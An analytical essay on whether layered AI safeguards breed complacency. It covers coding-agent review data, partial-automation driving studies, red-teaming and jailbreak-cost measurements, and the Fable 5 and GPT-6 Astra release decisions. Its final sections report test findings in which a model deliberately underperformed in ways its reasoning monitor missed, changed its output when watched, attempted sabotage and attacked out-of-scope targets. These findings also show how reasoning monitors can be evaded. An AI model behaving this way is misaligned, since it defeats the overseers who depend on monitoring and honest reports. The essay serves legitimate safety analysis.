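Independent records partly show what happens when people don't review an agent's work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some involved both).

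Those 80 cases are 28% of the reports, and about a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, so automatic approval might be no more common among accidents than in ordinary use. But the two figures come from different groups of users, and a proper comparison would need the number of sessions behind the 290 reports.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes made by AI agents and accepted by projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in May and June 2026. On GitHub, 44.3% of the changes had no comment or approval from a human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer varied by agent, from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. Programmers may have checked the other changes before submitting them. Different projects also use the agents for different work, so the comparison is weak evidence about the agents themselves.

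### Drivers whose cars steer themselves

Researchers can film drivers, so they have measured drivers' attention more directly than anyone has measured the attention of people supervising AI agents. A car with partial automation steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 29 drivers in the Boston area. Each driver had a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks and could choose when to use the system. The researchers used video to measure how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves or handled electronics on highways.

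IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups in a month-long study were distracted more with Pilot Assist on than when driving without it. Two groups of ten drivers each became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, of nine drivers, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

The third group had a newer version of the software, with more insistent warnings and steering assistance that cut out less often. Its members' training had also emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. The reassuring training might have made them less attentive, but the study can't separate this effect from those of the other differences. Drivers may also have turned on the automation when the road was easy, which would make it look more distracting than it was.

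### Learning to satisfy the reminders

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In another study by the same two institutions, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. If the car didn't detect a hand moving the wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver still didn't respond, it sounded alarms and could eventually stop and lock the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

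The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came when they had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while warnings that escalated fell by 64%.

Escalated warnings fell because Tesla drivers learned to stop the reminders before they escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. Around the reminders, drivers looked away from the road more, did other things more, and had both hands off the wheel more often. If Tesla had published only the fall in escalated warnings, drivers would have seemed to be paying more attention. IIHS concluded that the reminders were very effective at changing behavior but didn't necessarily make people attentive. Clicking "approve" has the same weakness as nudging the wheel, because a person can do either without looking.

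Some partial automation systems let drivers make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off, and this design may help. IIHS also surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Owners of systems that allow these adjustments were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when the road became nerve-racking, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These are survey answers rather than observed driving, but they suggest that people stay more involved when they still have something to do.

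### Distraction and crash rates

More distraction should lead to more crashes unless the automation prevents enough crashes to offset them. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation either increases or reduces crashes. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. Claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

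Police crash records from 17 states do not clearly show that partial automation prevents crashes. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower for Rogues with warnings and emergency braking, and 62% lower for those that also had partial automation. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slower roads, where drivers seldom use it. Cars with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights, which may explain some of the difference in crashes, since it was greatest in the dark.

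Inattention may have cancelled a real benefit, or the system may have had no benefit. The records can't establish which, because they don't show whether the system was on when a car crashed. They also don't rule out serious individual failures. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by US federal crash investigators, describes two Ford cars that hit stationary vehicles at highway speed while their drivers were using a hands-free system.

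Features that act only in an emergency have a much better record, and they still help when carmakers combine several of them. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 found 13% fewer property damage claims with automatic emergency braking alone. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that bundles of features cut claims by up to 39%. Buyers of better-equipped cars may drive more carefully, but these results are still evidence against the idea that every added safeguard makes people careless enough to cancel its benefit.

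Emergency braking doesn't change the driver's job, whereas partial automation takes over most of it but still requires the driver to keep watching. If the same difference holds for AI, a classifier that blocks a rare dangerous command in the background should cause less complacency than an agent that works alone for an hour and relies on the user to notice its mistakes. Auto mode combines the two, so the driving studies can't predict its overall effect.

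### Using a change of default as a test

Most of the AI figures compare people who chose different settings, and the models improved while the companies were collecting the data. The companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic released its August figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to choose measures on which auto mode did well.

That change of default offers a better test, much as seat belt laws did when US states adopted them at different times. From August 14, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set something else. Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm per user between the two groups over the following weeks, since both had access to the same models.

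Measuring harm per user would account for any increase in how much people use the agent, which comparing flagged sessions does not. Counting everyone whose default changed, including people who switched back, would keep cautious users from distorting the result. If harm per user fell by less than expected from the classifier's performance, the difference would be an estimate of the offset.

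## Tests of AI guardrails and the charge of safety theater

People who relax because of a safeguard lose part of its benefit. If the safeguard never worked well, there is little benefit to lose, and relaxing adds to the danger. Critics who call AI safeguards "safety theater" suspect that the safeguards never worked well. Tests support this suspicion for some systems and some kinds of misuse, but experts have needed hours to defeat the best-protected systems.

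### From hospital bracelets to AI

The phrase "safety theater" comes from "security theater". Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, credits the security expert Bruce Schneier with coining that term.

Schneier also defended security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes hospital bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carries a newborn out of the maternity ward. There had been about 233 infant abductions in the United States in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births. Schneier thought the bracelets were mainly there to reassure mothers, and he approved because the mothers' fear was greater than the danger. Reassurance does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are, and he thought this was the usual result when politicians and companies used security theater.

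Schneier could compare the fear of abduction with 22 years of records. Nobody has comparable figures for rare AI disasters, so it is much harder to tell whether a reassuring measure corrects people's fears or misleads them.

### Red-teaming without standards

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found harmful or risky behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they had fixed the problems. Only three exercises produced public examples of the harmful behavior, and none had its full cost disclosed.

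The exercises also varied widely. Some crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. Testers short of time sometimes kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. A company can therefore truthfully say that it red-teamed a model while telling the public almost nothing about its safety.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater. They still see some value in the work, because in every case it exposed problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose that testers state which version they attacked, what threat they had in mind, what resources they had, and who must fix the problems.

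The lack of canceled releases is weaker evidence than it may seem. A company can fix a problem instead of canceling, and a search of public reports will tend to miss models that a company quietly dropped.

A year later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found the practice too narrowly focused on technical weaknesses in models. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise says red teams should imitate real attacks on complete systems.

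### Benchmarks that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. They gave each of several dozen models a capability score, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

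| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28% to −43% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could train a bigger model, get better scores on these benchmarks, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The improvement may still be real, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. But it probably also knows more about weapons, so its overall risk could be higher.

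This criticism applies less to guardrails, because scores on the jailbreak tests did not rise with capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute later reached a similar conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition. The Institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defenses.

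### What a model can't know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may only tell someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary ones too. Jailbreak tests miss this kind of misuse because the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

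Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where the attack does its damage. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also favor monitoring, since an analyst who can look at hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request. They accept that training a model to refuse makes sense for material that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children.

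A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a property of the model, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. That seems right for layered safeguards. Refusal training is a poor defense against phishing, but it may be a good one against requests for detailed weapons instructions, which have few innocent uses.

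The setting also affects whether test results carry over to real use. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use in warning that doctor.

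### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on research into industrial disasters to argue that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, because the danger comes from how the parts interact. Kroll and colleagues cite Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

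By this argument, a developer can't establish that a product is safe by adding a filter and showing that the filter works. Kroll and colleagues also criticize the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The Claude Cowork vulnerability described earlier fits their account, because the sandbox worked as designed.

They still consider component tests necessary, and they report that organizations with strong safety records often use overlapping checks while watching for the new risks these create. The argument therefore supports testing the layers together, in the setting where people will use them, rather than removing them. It is also hard to refute, because no number of passed tests could prove that a complex system has no dangerous interactions left.

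### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Testers often look for a "universal jailbreak", one that works on many different harmful requests. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found one for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

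The effort required had increased, however. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. The Institute says that such progress followed the addition of more layers, including better training and real-time monitoring. This is evidence that extra layers can provide real protection, although it doesn't show whether the companies took more risks as a result.

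Progress has been uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies says his team needed about five hours to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse but much less time for other harmful requests. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Institute had also announced an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. Models that anyone can download are even harder to protect, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards.

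In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI compared four developers' models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

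| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made attacks much more effective. About 6% of the random attacks against Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A safeguard that looks adequate against a careless attacker can be almost useless against a skilled one. Newer models weren't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

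A score of zero doesn't mean that a model is secure. Even with no successes in 500 expert-guided attacks, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 0.6%. FAR.AI left out some of the more powerful attack methods, and its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings."

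Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. The chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against the Google model and 51% against OpenAI's. Low rates per attempt therefore protect best when the developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

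### The cost of blocking harmless work

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones. To avoid rewarding this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Models can refuse harmless requests, as in a test cited by Feffer and colleagues where one wouldn't explain how to buy a can of Coke.

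False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of them while blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests is dangerous. The harmless ones might come from a student studying viruses or an engineer trying to fix a security flaw. A person reviewing the blocked requests would see almost only false alarms, and could become less attentive as a result.

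The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse is easier to block when few legitimate uses resemble it, which may be one reason why biological safeguards are stronger than others. In cybersecurity, a classifier strict enough to stop most attackers would also stop many defenders.

A security engineer who keeps getting refusals could continue the same work on a model with weaker safeguards, much as some Claude Code users wrote rules to skip permission prompts. None of these tests measured how often blocked users switch models.

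Refusals are also the part of a safeguard that users see most, but they are a poor guide to its strength. When a harmless question gets blocked, this shows only that the classifier reacted to that question, not how long it would hold up against an expert trying to bypass it. The user may still conclude that the system is strict and therefore safe. The Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in areas that they otherwise protected.

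### What an imperfect barrier can still do

A safeguard that took an expert seven hours to break can still be useful. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, and many people would presumably give up after a few refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may deter some people from trying.

How much harm safeguards prevent depends on who gives up. If 1,000 people try to misuse a model, its safeguards might stop all but the 50 most determined. If everyone would do equal damage, the safeguards prevent 95% of the harm. If each of those 50 would do 20 times as much damage as each of the others, the safeguards prevent only about half.

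FAR.AI warns that an attacker who fails with one model can try another. Strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. Safeguards help most when the protected model can do something dangerous that weaker models can't. Once an expert publishes a universal jailbreak, novices can use it too, at least until the developer blocks it.

The Institute expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper and more widely available, but it defends safeguards because it thinks strong protection on the leading models can delay this. The delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", is useful only if governments and companies use it to strengthen their defenses. If they treat the safeguards as a permanent solution and put off other precautions, they lose much of the benefit, which would be risk compensation on a larger scale.

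### A test for safety theater

These results suggest testing a charge of safety theater by comparing the protection a company claims with the protection testers have measured against the same threat. The company would need to specify who it expects to attack, what they want, and how much time, money and skill they have. Anthropic did part of this when it published a list of the harms that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent.

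The table applies the test to four claims that a company or government might make.

| Claim | Measurement | Does the claim match? |
|---|---|---|
| This system's safeguards slow down experts who want help with biological weapons | More than seven hours of expert work, up from 10 minutes for another system | Yes, for the system tested |
| AI safeguards have become 40 times stronger | The same comparison of two systems in one area | No, it is too broad |
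| GPT-5.6 Sol withstands common, inexpensive attacks | No universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts | Yes, for the attacks tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol can't be made to help with cyberattacks | A reported universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | No |

The second claim resembles one in a UK government press release, which said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to hours "between model generations" and called this a roughly 40-fold improvement. An accurate statement would have been that one system took about 40 times as long to defeat as another on one kind of request.

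By this test, whether a safeguard is theater depends on whether its developer exaggerates how well it works, regardless of how strong it is or what the developer intended. For layered safeguards, testers should measure the layers together and report how much harmless work they block. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that some developers and outside researchers have begun using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, accounting for how well the controls work together.

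The comparison can show that a claim is exaggerated, but not whether anyone believed it. To find out, a researcher could ask customers, executives and regulators how long they think an expert would need to defeat a particular system, then compare their answers with the measured time. People who guess several weeks when the measured time is seven hours have false confidence, even if the developer never exaggerated. The researcher could then tell a random half of them the measured time and see whether they use the system more cautiously.

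## Release decisions that cited layered safeguards

AI companies use safeguard tests to help decide whether to release a model. Under their safety frameworks, a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability needs stronger safeguards before the public can use it. In the documents published with such models, companies sometimes cite the safeguards as a reason for the release, which makes these documents relevant to the debate about risk compensation. The best-documented cases are two releases from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

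### A brake or a permit

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

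Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk.

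In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons-related capabilities. In July, OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. These were the first models either company released on such terms.

A framework of this kind can delay a model that the company would otherwise have released sooner, with weaker safeguards. It can also lead to the release of a model that the company would otherwise have kept back, if the finished safeguards persuade its leaders or the public that a release is acceptable. The same rule can delay a model one month and justify its release the next. Risk compensation requires the second effect, but that effect alone doesn't show that the public ends up worse off.

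Safeguards can also affect how closely a company examines a model's abilities. Anthropic says that when a model has passed a threshold but safeguards keep the risk low, it may analyze in less detail whether the model really passed it. This saves effort on a question that no longer changes the decision, but it is also a written example of a company relaxing one check because of another. If the safeguards turned out to be weak, the company would know less about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic made little use of this option for Mythos 5, whose system card runs to more than 300 pages.

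Axios reports in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public, writing that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release." Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that the two decisions were less than three months apart.

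Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is somewhat better at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview, so the model itself had not become less dangerous. In one test, Anthropic asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was already publicly available.

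The main new protection is a set of safety classifiers. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

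Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to make the model generally available in a safe way "as soon as we could." To do this, Anthropic made the classifiers stricter than it wanted them to be in the long run. They triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of which were harmless. Anthropic therefore achieved the early release partly by accepting a less useful product, which is better for safety than accepting weaker protection.

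The system card describes several attempts to get help with cyberattacks despite the safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
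| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One attack on Firefox, after five days spent adapting an earlier jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions within hours, and parts of longer attacks after about two more days |

These results support a narrower claim than the launch announcement suggests. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, the public bounty involved roughly that much work and was run on Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards. Participants also couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The announcement did disclose that the UK institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak.

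### Whether the safeguards made the difference

The release of Fable 5 comes closer than most to showing that safeguards changed a company's decision. Anthropic withheld a model because it lacked adequate safeguards, said what would change its mind, and released a slightly more capable model after building them. It also said the model could cause serious damage without them. Anthropic probably would not have released the same model to everyone on June 9 without new safeguards.

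Other changes between April and June might also have encouraged a wider release. Anthropic could offer the new model at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and competitors were improving their own models. Anthropic's stated reasons show that safeguards were a condition of the release, but they don't show how much later the release would have come, or in what form, if the safeguards had taken longer.

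In cybersecurity, Anthropic's own judgment, rather than its written framework, decided both when it held back release in April and when it allowed release in June. The company put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, for models that still need people's help to carry out large attacks, but chose to add the stronger safeguards anyway.

A release's effect on total risk depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic says Fable 5 is much less risky with its biological safeguards than without them, but it also judges the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model," and very uncertain. Both statements can be true because the safeguards reduce, but do not eliminate, the risk added by building and releasing the model.

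This partly resembles the step in Trammell's model where more safety work leads a lab to deploy a system it had been holding back. However, some of the added risk comes from Fable 5's existence rather than its release, since a government could try to steal the unprotected version whether or not Anthropic sold it. For cyberattacks, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives users no more help than Opus 4.8, because that weaker model handles the blocked requests. If that is right, the general release adds little cyber risk as long as the classifiers work.

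Most attackers in these tests had to get past both the model's own refusals and the classifiers. Testing the layers together gives better evidence than scoring each one separately. But the tests did not measure how much the 30-day records or the search for patterns of misuse would add, so the complete system could be stronger than the part that was tested.

Anthropic had said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic itself decided to release the model after several outside groups had tested the safeguards, but before the UK AI Security Institute had finished testing whether they met that expectation. The institute's red-teamers warned that their time to a jailbreak was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength, because they had little time and were using new methods.

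### Three days on the market

The US government stopped the release on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

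Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company also said its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still can't reach the dangerous ones. It said the Amazon researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside this margin.

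The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this particular bypass gave attackers little. But the account comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale, and the government took the report seriously enough to impose controls. Nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

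- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

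The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against a new one. The bypass also doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic had become careless, since the company had warned at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. The episode does show that an outside authority can slow or stop a release after the developer's own process has approved it. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. This would let testers find such problems before the public does, although the promise doesn't by itself give them the power to block a release.

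### Astra's delay and release

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. The company had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, and one large training run did not restart until August 28.

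On September 1 OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the first for any model, and released the model two days later. The evidence for the rating was strong. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work without advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

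OpenAI says it would not have released Astra without stronger safeguards, because its framework didn't allow it. The restrictions on the public version make this more believable. When OpenAI asked Astra to write code proving that a vulnerability was exploitable, the public version completed 2.4% of the tasks, while Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders, completed 92%. The general public therefore did not get most of the ability that had caused the delay, unless they could defeat the safeguards. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the limits will also prevent some businesses and agencies from doing defensive work.

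OpenAI tested its layers of misuse safeguards together by trying old jailbreaks, variations on them and new ones against the model with the safeguards switched on. The searches for new jailbreaks found some that worked, and the company added protections against them. One part of this testing used the equivalent of about 23 years of computing on a single A100 chip. Four private companies also attacked the system, and their job was easier because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which included whether the jailbroken model could still do difficult work.

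OpenAI also tried to reduce shared failures in its biology safeguards by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers. But it doesn't report how often the layers still miss the same request, so its published results don't show how much this separation helped.

### A weaker monitor and a better-behaved model

OpenAI's other concern was that Astra might do something harmful without being asked. One layer of protection against this had become weaker. OpenAI found that monitors could learn much less from reading Astra's written reasoning than from reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. The table shows three of the changes behind this finding. The UK AI Security Institute measured the last one.

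| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, at medium length | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| How often a monitor of its reasoning notices that it is deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, when told to hide this | nearly 100% | under 11% |
| Length of math problems that it can solve half the time without writing out any reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

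Astra can therefore do more work that a monitor can't read, and control more of what the monitor does read. In one test, Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything.

Monitors that also see the model's actions did much better. A sensitive monitor with a full view caught nearly all of the sabotage that testers told Astra to attempt in a copy of OpenAI's systems. But the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately. Deliberate failure on a test is especially hard to catch because it looks like an honest mistake, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly failing on purpose.

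OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model had behaved better in tests. It wrote that these results "make us confident in still deploying this model." This is an unusually clear example of a company accepting a weaker layer of safeguards because another had improved. It isn't evidence that the better behavior made anyone less careful, since OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of Astra's work.

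Such a trade is reasonable if the evidence for the strong layer doesn't depend on the weak one, but here it partly does. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff and counted serious misbehavior, which it judged from the models' written reasoning. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, but half of the cases hadn't shown in its reasoning, the result would have looked about the same.

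Other tests don't have this weakness. OpenAI gave both models nearly impossible hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. At its highest level of effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Testers can see such an attack in a model's actions, whatever the model writes. Astra's behavior therefore probably did improve, at least in situations like those OpenAI tested.

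Outside tests were less reassuring. The UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real situation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found few cases of misbehavior but many in which Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of those mentions and the short testing period, Apollo thought the low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence either way.

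OpenAI mostly tested these two layers separately. It measured how often Astra misbehaves with the outside safeguards off, and how well monitors work when testers tell Astra to misbehave. Multiplying the misbehavior rate by the monitors' miss rate could be misleading. If Astra attempts something harmful in 1 in 10,000 tasks and its monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000. But if Astra hides its reasoning in most of the cases where it misbehaves, and the monitor misses 90% of those, the combined rate could be almost nine times as high.

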